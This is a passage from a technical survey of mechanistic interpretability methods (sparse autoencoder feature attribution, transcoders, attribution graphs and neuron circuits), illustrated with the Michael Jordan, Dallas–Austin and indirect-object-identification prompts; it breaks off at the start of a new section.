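The information then has to get from the name to the final token, which is a job for attention heads. To find the heads, Batson and colleagues worked directly from the model's weights. For each head $h$ they computed

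$$U\,\mathrm{norm}(W_h d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of the basketball feature, $W_h$ is the product of the matrices that determine what the head copies, norm is the final normalisation and $U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many heads in many layers raised "basketball" well above "golf", and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The tokens they promoted most included "basket" and "NBA". The same heads turned the baseball feature into baseball words and the tennis feature into tennis words.

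This last step best illustrates the claim that a dictionary can stand in for more prompts. Batson and colleagues fed two more directions through the same matrices and learned that the heads handle sports in general. But the calculation only shows what a head would write if it attended to a position with a given feature, not whether it attends to "Jordan" on this prompt.

### The same behaviour with 1,500 athletes

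Batson and colleagues chose this behaviour because researchers at Google DeepMind had already studied it with a dataset. Those researchers used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could name the right sport for many athletes. They narrowed a longer list to about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. (Batson and colleagues list tennis instead of American football, apparently by mistake.) The DeepMind team began each prompt with a sentence about Tiger Woods and golf, so that the model would predict a sport without favouring any of the three.

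They then path-patched each head and MLP, using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Only a few had much direct effect on the answer. The most important heads attended mainly to the last token of the athlete's name, and one of them, head 20 in layer 16, also supplied much of what the next five passed on. To test its role, the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name with a linear classifier built from this head's weights and the output matrix. The classifier gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

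The same classifier, applied to earlier layers, was about 90% accurate by layer 6. Mean-ablating the attention layers from layer 2 onwards did little harm. The team concluded that the first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete, and later heads extract the sport.

Batson and colleagues used three prompts to recover the outline of the last of these stages in a different model. By the middle layers, the sport is present at the name, and a set of heads can turn it into the answer. This is encouraging but not an independent discovery, because they knew from the earlier study to score the features at the last token of the name.

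Unlike the three prompts, the dataset also showed how often the account holds and let the team locate the lookup in particular layers. An SAE at layer 9 shows only that the lookup has got far enough by then for the sport to be present. The dataset also showed that one head was consistently important only for baseball players, and another only for basketball players and some baseball players. Batson and colleagues found instead that the same heads act on all three sports. The two teams studied different models, but their results could both hold for the same model, because the Google DeepMind team measured what heads contribute on real prompts and Batson and colleagues calculated what heads are able to write. A head that can translate any sport into words may still contribute to only some of the answers.

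In another result from the dataset, the Google DeepMind team could read an athlete's sport fairly accurately from the name alone, without any question about sport. A model seems to look up the sport whenever the name appears. A basketball feature would therefore probably be active at "Jordan" even in a sentence about his shoes, so its activity is poor evidence that the model is using the feature. The gradient term in the score at least ties the feature to a particular answer.

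### Full names and first names

In the note's most interesting result, which Batson and colleagues hadn't been looking for, several features that respond to the ends of names had substantial scores for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". One was active on "Judas Priest" (the band), another on "John Cena" and a third on "Carl Jung". The difference in scores suggested that the model recognises Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth by their full names, but associates tennis with the first name "Serena" alone.

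If the first name is enough, the model should give the same answer when the surname is wrong. Batson and colleagues tested this by changing the surnames of a handful of athletes to "Smith", as in "Fact: Serena Smith plays the sport of". The model's answer stayed the same in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had scored low on the original prompt. Where the feature had scored high, changing the surname made the prediction worse.

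This is better evidence for the feature-first approach than the basketball feature is. Anyone could have guessed that a model represents basketball somewhere between reading "Michael Jordan" and predicting "basketball", but it is much less obvious that it would identify some athletes by one name and others by two, and that prediction could easily have failed. The Google DeepMind team had noticed that their main head sometimes attended to the second-to-last token of a name. They conjectured in a footnote that the model identifies some athletes before the name is complete, but didn't pursue it. Batson and colleagues could use the feature scores to tell which athletes these might be.

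The test supports the claim about names more strongly than any claim about the feature. Batson and colleagues changed the prompt but didn't intervene on the feature directly, so the feature may accompany the recognition of full names without contributing to it. They don't say how many athletes they tried, and "Smith" was the only replacement surname. The test is also, in effect, a small dataset of contrasting prompts. The researchers still needed such prompts, but they used the features to decide which ones to write.

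### What the researcher still has to supply

The method uses a single prompt, but its measure also depends on a contrast word, "golf", which Batson and colleagues included to exclude features that promote sports in general. A counterfactual prompt serves a similar purpose in dataset-first analysis, and the choice of contrast matters in both cases. For example, a feature for team games might favour "basketball" strongly over "golf" but not at all over "baseball". With the same prompt and activation, it would score high if the contrast word were "golf" and near zero if it were "baseball".

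Templeton and colleagues ran into this problem with the Kobe Bryant prompt, which they describe as a somewhat cherry-picked example. With some choices of contrasting token, the top features had to do with trivia questions or geographical locations in general. They suspect that such features steer the model towards naming a city rather than continuing the sentence some other way. That is relevant to the output, but it is a separate question from which city the model names. The researcher still defines the behaviour by choosing two tokens to compare. This is far less work than writing 15 templates, but it requires an answer that a single token can express and a sensible alternative to it.

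The hypotheses are also limited to concepts that have features in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million entries (about 12 million of them ever active). Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of broader features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A researcher reading a ranked list of single features could easily overlook such a combination.

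Unlike Marks and colleagues, Batson and colleagues give no score for the error term, so it is unclear how much of the effect lies outside the dictionary. An SAE at one layer also shows only one stage of the computation. On some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found only features that reflected the input or the output, probably because the intermediate steps took place at other layers. Later methods trace how features influence one another across layers.

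It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits with gradients, and that about 100 neurons can control subject–verb agreement, far fewer than Marks and colleagues needed. If this result holds for other behaviours, researchers could score neurons on a single prompt and look up stored examples for each, without training an SAE. Lindsey and colleagues list other sources of hypotheses, including large numbers of linear probes, the model's written reasoning, and its answers to well-chosen prompts.

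### Which checks the note reports

The editors of the Anthropic collection ask readers to treat its contents like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. For the sports example, Batson and colleagues report the repetition with two more athletes, the surname test, and how the same heads behave on three features. They chose the three athletes as clear cases and don't report how often the basketball feature ranks first for other basketball players.

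They report no ablation or patching of the features or the heads, so the claim that these parts cause the answer is based on gradients and a calculation from the weights. They don't give the heads' attention patterns on the prompt, or the share of the logit difference that the proposed parts account for. They also don't compare the top features with others of similar activation, which would show whether the score identified the right ones. They therefore have no figure comparable to the 98% from the athlete study. Some of these checks would have taken little compute. For example, one extra run of the model with the basketball feature set to zero at "Jordan" would have shown how much the preference for "basketball" depends on that feature.

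## Tracing how features influence one another on a prompt

A circuit consists of parts and the connections between them, and a ranked list of important features gives only the parts. Consider the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which even a fairly small language model can complete with "Austin". Suppose that features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals all have high attribution scores. The Dallas feature may have activated the Texas feature, which then raised the model's score for "Austin". Or the Dallas feature may have raised that score directly, with the Texas feature adding to it separately. The list could look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure how strongly each feature influences each later one.

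### Why MLPs get in the way

An SAE feature can influence a later one because the residual stream carries its direction forward. That part of the effect is easy to calculate. But the feature also changes the input to every MLP on the way, and the effects of those changes are much harder to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an SAE feature is typically spread across many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function.

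The usual gradient estimate does give a number for the connection. If $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one and $y$ the activation of the MLP between them, the estimate is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

But $\partial y / \partial z$ depends on everything else in the MLP's input. For example, suppose an MLP has a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + q - 3)$, where $q$ is the activation of another feature, and let $z'$ equal the neuron's output. When $z = 2$ and $q = 0$, the neuron is off, so the slope and the connection's score are both 0. If $q$ rises to 2, the slope becomes 1 and the score becomes 2. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and each can switch the connection on or off in this way.

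Even an accurate score is therefore hard to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who uses patching on one prompt and finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The result doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts, as Marks and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement, gives a more general answer but no longer describes any single prompt.

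### Freezing the attention pattern

Attention layers are easier to handle. A head's output is nonlinear because of the softmax that produces the attention pattern and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream beforehand. A researcher can record the attention pattern and the normalisation scale on a given prompt and treat them as constants. The head is then linear, because it only adds up vectors from earlier positions in fixed proportions and multiplies the sum by fixed matrices.

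Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to trace features through GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE for each of the 12 attention layers, on the outputs of the layer's heads laid end to end. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constant terms, the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$ is

$$f_i^{\text{pre}}(t) = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\; w_{i,h} \cdot v^h_s$$

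Here $A^h_{ts}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention on position $s$, $v^h_s$ is the vector the head would copy from that position, and $w_{i,h}$ is the section of the SAE's encoder that applies to this head. Each term is the contribution of one head and one earlier token. If a head gives a token 80% of its attention and the dot product is 5, that token contributes 4.

The copied vector is a linear function of the residual stream at position $s$, so each term can be split again among the parts that contributed to the stream. The output of an earlier attention layer is also a sum of SAE features and an error term, so the researcher can pick the feature that contributed most and repeat the calculation for it. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive direct feature attribution and released a tool that runs it on GPT-2 Small for any prompt.

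The tool can trace influence only from one attention layer to another. The recursion stops when a contribution comes from an MLP, because the MLP's output isn't a linear function of its input. That would be a serious gap for the Dallas prompt. The Google DeepMind study of athletes located the lookup of facts in the MLPs, so the step from Dallas to Texas probably happens there too.

### Transcoders

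A transcoder removes the obstacle by standing in for the MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output. Training minimises the average of

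$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

Apart from the target, the loss is the same as for an SAE.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the earlier feature has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 2 to the later feature's input. Each feature still applies a ReLU to its own total, but there are no longer any neurons between one feature and the next. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so researchers can also study connections without a prompt. For influence that passes from one token to another, the formula also includes the weights of an attention head and its frozen attention pattern.

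To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature and keep the $k$ earlier features that contribute most to it. They then find the top contributors to each of those and keep only the $k$ most important paths. They repeat this step until the paths are long enough, then merge them into a circuit.

Transcoder features seem to be about as good as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, trained at the same layer of Pythia-410M, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at combining sparsity with low damage to the model's predictions. However, these comparisons concern the output, and a transcoder can predict an MLP's output well while computing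 it differently from the MLP.

### Transcoders that span layers

Using one transcoder per layer still leaves long, repetitive paths. Models often keep information available by amplifying it in successive layers, and each layer's transcoder learns its own feature for it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path through per-layer transcoders consists of seven Copenhagen features in a row. If one of them is missing from its transcoder's dictionary, the trace breaks off there.

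Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the MLP there, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

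JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. All the layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, a higher activation adds almost nothing to the penalty.

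On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the input to the output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to interpret, but it can hide a real mechanism. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it misrepresents the model if the model does work that way.

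The largest cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model, which is the same size as the one Batson and colleagues used to study Michael Jordan, had 10 million features. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Replacing a model's MLPs with its transcoder produces a replacement model that can run by itself. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of the test prompts. These were random passages from public text where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding confident predictions makes the test harder, and excluding wrong ones may make it easier, so the match rate on ordinary text could be different. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token on half the test prompts is a poor substitute, and Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately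 for each prompt.

### Building the graph for the Dallas prompt

The Dallas prompt comes from a companion study in which the same Anthropic team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, reproduced the result with an open-source library and Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
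2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values, and add the transcoder's error at each layer and token back in as a constant. The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. Create a node for each token of the prompt, each feature active at each position, each error term and each likely next token. The library includes the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability.
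4. For each feature and output node, run one backward pass to get the strength of the edges from all earlier nodes.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and put similar ones into groups, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes.

Adding back the errors guarantees the exact match in step 2, however bad the transcoder is. Poor reconstruction shows up as influential error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

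The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector that it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ sums up every frozen linear path from that layer and token to the target, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, since no single matrix in the model contains it. In the simplest case, where both features are at the same token and the only path is the residual stream, it reduces to the dot product of decoder and encoder that Dunefsky and colleagues use.

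Because everything between the nodes is linear, a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold. The edges are therefore exact for the local replacement model, whereas the gradient scores for SAE features only approximate the effect of a change. The edges aren't exact for the original model, where a change would also affect attention patterns and MLPs.

Pruning has to take account of indirect influence. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total for each target, so that a node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

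$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

An invented fragment of the Dallas graph shows the effect:

| Source | Target | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | "Austin" | 3 | 0.50 |
| Feature that promotes capitals | "Austin" | 2 | 0.33 |
| Token "Dallas" | "Austin" | 1 | 0.17 |
| Token "Dallas" | Texas feature | 4 | 0.80 |
| Error term | Texas feature | 1 | 0.20 |
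| Token "capital" | Feature that promotes capitals | 2 | 1.00 |

"Dallas" has the weakest direct edge to the answer, "Austin", at 0.17. But it also supplies 0.80 of the input to the Texas feature, which supplies 0.50 of the input to "Austin", so its total influence is 0.17 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.57, the largest of any node. Pruning by direct edges alone might have removed it. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.

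In the graph for Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", as the Anthropic team had in Claude. When they suppressed those features and boosted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model's top answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph thus supports the two-step explanation over a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

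Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph for the Michael Jordan prompt. In the 18-layer model, it has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Some features at the name also act on the answer directly through attention heads, as Batson and colleagues had calculated. The graph also shows how the question contributes, which a list of features at "Jordan" alone couldn't include. How the model recognises the name is still unclear. Ameisen and colleagues grouped a mixture of features at the name into one supernode, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

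### How much of the computation the graphs cover

A raw graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from tokens and features and not from error terms. Pruned nodes count as errors. For one graph, of a model completing an invented acronym, the trade-off was:

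| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is a stricter measure, counting only influence that originates in the prompt's tokens rather than in an error. In the invented Dallas fragment it would be 0.90, since the error term supplies the remaining 0.10. On a real sentence from a patent document, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Shorter paths are an advantage because each error blocks every longer path behind it.

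These scores apply to the whole pruned graph. Published diagrams show even fewer nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour those nodes account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. A diagram of the Dallas, Texas and Austin features therefore has no score comparable to the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit of heads.

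Drawing the diagram also takes considerable judgement. Three different features may respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, even though only its initial D matters for the acronym. Researchers group such features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes one attempt, which groups features by how they respond to prompts that vary the relevant concepts, so it again requires a small set of contrasting prompts. On two graphs about capitals, the resulting subgraphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

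The tools have become easy to use. The circuit-tracer library works on models of up to 14 billion parameters if someone has trained transcoders for them, and people can build graphs for two small models on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. A user needs to supply only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with earlier software for feature circuits, which required a dataset and a choice of measure.

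In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This figure is a rough personal judgement by people who knew the method well and chose the prompts themselves, and it doesn't measure how often the explanations were correct. The team describes its published examples as successes, so they are a selected sample. Someone who starts with a single prompt will probably learn little from its graph.

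### Error nodes, attention and inactive features

Some graphs fail because the transcoder can't represent the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters and misplaced capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. Features related to refusal appeared at the end of the prompt, but the graph couldn't show what had activated them. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on strange text like this, which is a problem for safety researchers who may want to study such prompts.

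Freezing the attention patterns causes a different problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly includes an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to that word. The head does so because the word before "Sally" matches the current one, and the graph misses this because the attention patterns are fixed in advance. Older methods based on heads could explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph is in some ways a step backwards.

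The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature at option B, but it omits the step of identifying 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that are active on correct answers and affect the result, presumably by directing attention to the right option.

Extending the graphs to attention is difficult because an attention score depends on two positions at once. If the residual streams at positions $t$ and $s$ are both sums of features, the score that determines how much head $h$ attends from $t$ to $s$ is approximately

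$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; d_i^{\top} W^h d_j$$

where $W^h$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A contribution therefore belongs to a pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs to consider for each pair of tokens. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues tackled the problem in *Tracing Attention Computation*, which, as Hanna and colleagues summarise it, brings SAEs for attention or the residual stream into the graph. The version of circuit-tracer that they describe doesn't yet include this.

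The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is what matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team found features that represent being unable to answer, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the suppressed features would otherwise have been active, but they don't appear in the graph. The team found them by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones such as "Michael Batkin". Ameisen and colleagues expect such contrasting pairs to be essential for many circuit analyses. For behaviours that depend on suppression, researchers therefore still need contrasting prompts, one of the main ingredients of a curated dataset, to find a hypothesis and not only to test it.

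### An unsuccessful attempt with SAE features

Transcoders might seem unnecessary if gradients between ordinary SAE features worked well enough. David Udell describes a project that used these gradients in GPT-2 Small. The team adapted the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to explain one prompt at a time, without averaging over a dataset. In each part of each layer, it kept the features with the highest attribution scores for the loss, and it estimated the edges between them with more gradients. It then subtracted any influence that passed through a third feature, to avoid counting it twice.

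On five prompts, the team checked whether the highest-scoring feature just before the output promoted the token that the model predicted. It did for "Copyright (C", where the model predicts a closing bracket, and for "To be or not to be, that is the", where it predicts "question". On "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%, but the top feature promoted various surnames that go with Michael. Tracing back from the two successful features explained little more. The strongest influences on the bracket feature were two uninterpretable features and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the uninterpretable features also influenced the question feature.

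Requiring a single feature to predict the answer is a strict test. A feature for surnames that follow "Michael" and a feature for basketball could together predict "Jordan", even if neither does alone. The uninformative edges are a more serious problem, because the edges were supposed to explain why each feature was active. The team also found that ablating features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the output. On this evidence, the features may well matter to the model, but the estimated connections between them don't explain how it reached its answer.

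Udell concludes that SAEs give only local approximations, and that cross-layer transcoders succeed because they approximate the model across layers. The results do differ, but this explanation is uncertain because Ameisen and colleagues also used transcoders where the GPT-2 project used SAEs, studied a much more capable model in their clearest examples, and grouped related features by hand. Udell's team didn't try transcoders on its five prompts. The circuit-tracer paper also includes a successful graph made with separate transcoders for each layer, for a Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt. The graph has distinct groups of features for basketball and for Spanish, and turning off the Spanish group made Gemma-2 2B continue in English. Spanning layers evidently helps, but a graph can be informative without it. Exact edges across the MLPs may matter at least as much.

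### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

All these methods are based on the assumption that neurons are the wrong units. Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, after the final matrix has mixed the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject–verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons' activations before that matrix than when built from the MLP's output.

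A better attribution method, RelP, closed the modest gap that remained between neurons and SAE features. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but it also freezes part of each neuron's nonlinear function. In Llama that function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76. Multiplying the ordinary gradient at that point, 1.09, by 2 gives 2.18, which is too high. RelP treats $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ as a constant slope, and 0.88 × 2 gives the correct output of 1.76. When the model multiplies two quantities, another rule divides the credit between them. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten to compute the averaged gradients of Marks and colleagues.

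With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the model's performance. The researchers based the circuit on scores from 300 pairs of sentences. They still found small, faithful circuits of neurons when they repeated the search with only one sentence from each pair and zero as the baseline. However, the measure still compared the correct verb form with the wrong one, so the researchers were still specifying the contrast.

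Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas prompt in the chat version of the same model. They found 257 neurons with high scores and chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups (Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital, and saying "Austin"), consistent with the groups from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's activation changed the model's top answer for every group except states. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

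Two models and two kinds of unit give much the same picture, which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. It is weaker evidence that the researchers would have found the step from neurons alone, because they knew from the earlier study which groups to expect. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one in the "Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

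The two groups also use different measures. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored much higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. But they first set every neuron below a threshold to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would use neurons with the same tracing method and no threshold. Arora and colleagues instead compare how many units are needed to reach a given faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit of neurons is still too large for a person to understand easily. When they also tested edges, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

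Using neurons instead of a dictionary would save compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, one of Nvidia's processors for AI. Neurons are already part of the model and leave no reconstruction error, but they still need labels. Arora and colleagues used descriptions from a separate system that proposed 20 for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Interpreting neurons would therefore still require a large collection of general text.

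## Known behaviours studied both ways

Researchers have applied learned features to several behaviours that others had already analysed with a dataset, so the features can be compared with a published account. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because the researchers already knew roughly where in the model to look.

### What "position" means in indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues did not determine what the positional signal from the S-inhibition heads they found represents. Kissane and colleagues investigated this using the SAEs they had trained on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small.

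Kissane and colleagues first checked whether the SAEs preserve the information that the task requires. They replaced the attention output with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, leaving out the error term. The logit difference stayed about the same with the SAEs for layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably with those for layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose with those for the last three layers, but the model's predictions as a whole moved far from the originals, as measured by KL divergence. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these last SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit difference.

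The SAEs were therefore good enough for the middle of the circuit, where the induction heads detect the repetition, but not for the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. This ruled out a circuit of features running from the input to the output. The SAEs possibly did worse in the late layers because those layers need a separate feature for each name, while the middle layers need only general features, such as "this token is a repeat". Any one name is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE has few chances to learn its feature.

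Kissane and colleagues then looked at layer 5, which contains induction heads. Across 100 prompts, hundreds of its features were active at least once at the second occurrence of the repeated name. The team set each one to zero in turn, and only three of these ablations lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Ablating the error term had little effect by comparison. The same three features stood out when the team patched only the path from each feature to the S-inhibition heads.

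All three features are active on repeated tokens and seem to depend on the word "and". Two matter when the repeated name first appeared before "and", as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John". The third matters when it first appeared after "and", as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John". This suggested that the positional signal is simply whether the name came before or after "and". The features with the largest effects in layers 3 and 6 followed the same pattern.

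To test the idea, Kissane and colleagues put the SAEs aside. They patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the name, using values from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% means that the logit difference is unchanged and 0% means that it is no better than with those outputs set to zero:

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two occurrences | 93% |
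| "and" replaced by "plus" | 67.8% |
| "and" replaced by "with" | 46.9% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43.6% |
| "and" replaced by a comma | 34.5% |
| "and" replaced by "besides" | 33.2% |
| "and" replaced by "including" | 28.9% |

The first row is evidence against the signal being either absolute position or the distance between the two occurrences, since the altered prompts changed both. Wang and colleagues had expected the signal to be mostly relative position. The other rows are evidence against a more general signal, such as "this was the second name in the sentence", because replacing "and" doesn't change the order of the names.

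However, the claim that the signal depends solely on "and" is too strong. A good part of the logit difference remains after every replacement, and the most remains with "plus", the word closest in meaning to "and". The model may respond somewhat to any word that joins two names, and the layer 3 feature also responds to "or". The name itself may still matter despite the 93% figure, because the patch covers only two attention layers and the S-inhibition heads can still get the name from the token they attend to.

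The features nonetheless led the researchers to discover the importance of the word "and". All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and", so averaging over more sentences built from these templates could never have revealed this. Someone without an SAE could have thought of replacing the word, but the features gave the researchers a reason to try it.

However, Kissane and colleagues averaged over prompts with both orders of the names, and a single prompt would probably have revealed only the features for its own order. They also knew from the original circuit which layers and which token to examine.

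### A correction to the S-inhibition heads

In the same study, Kissane and colleagues used features to explain part of an attention score, which attribution graphs leave out. The score measures how strongly a name mover head attends from the final token to the second name in the sentence. They followed one path that contributes to it, from layer 5 through a single S-inhibition head to a single name mover. Like a full attention score, the path's contribution is a sum of terms for pairs of features. Each pair has one feature from layer 5 at the repeated name and one from the residual stream at the second name.

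Just eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts. Each pair combines one of four layer 5 features that depend on "and" with one of two residual stream features that are active on names following "and". Together, the terms involving an error term explained about 15%.

The effect of these pairs depends on the order of the names. If the repeated name came after "and", the pairs reduce the name mover's attention to it, which is the inhibition that gave the heads their name. If the repeated name came before "and", the pairs increase attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer. The S-inhibition heads thus seem to promote the right name on some prompts and suppress the wrong one on others. The 62% applies to one path, so it doesn't show how much of the model's answer depends on this mechanism.

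### SAEs against dictionaries built with labels

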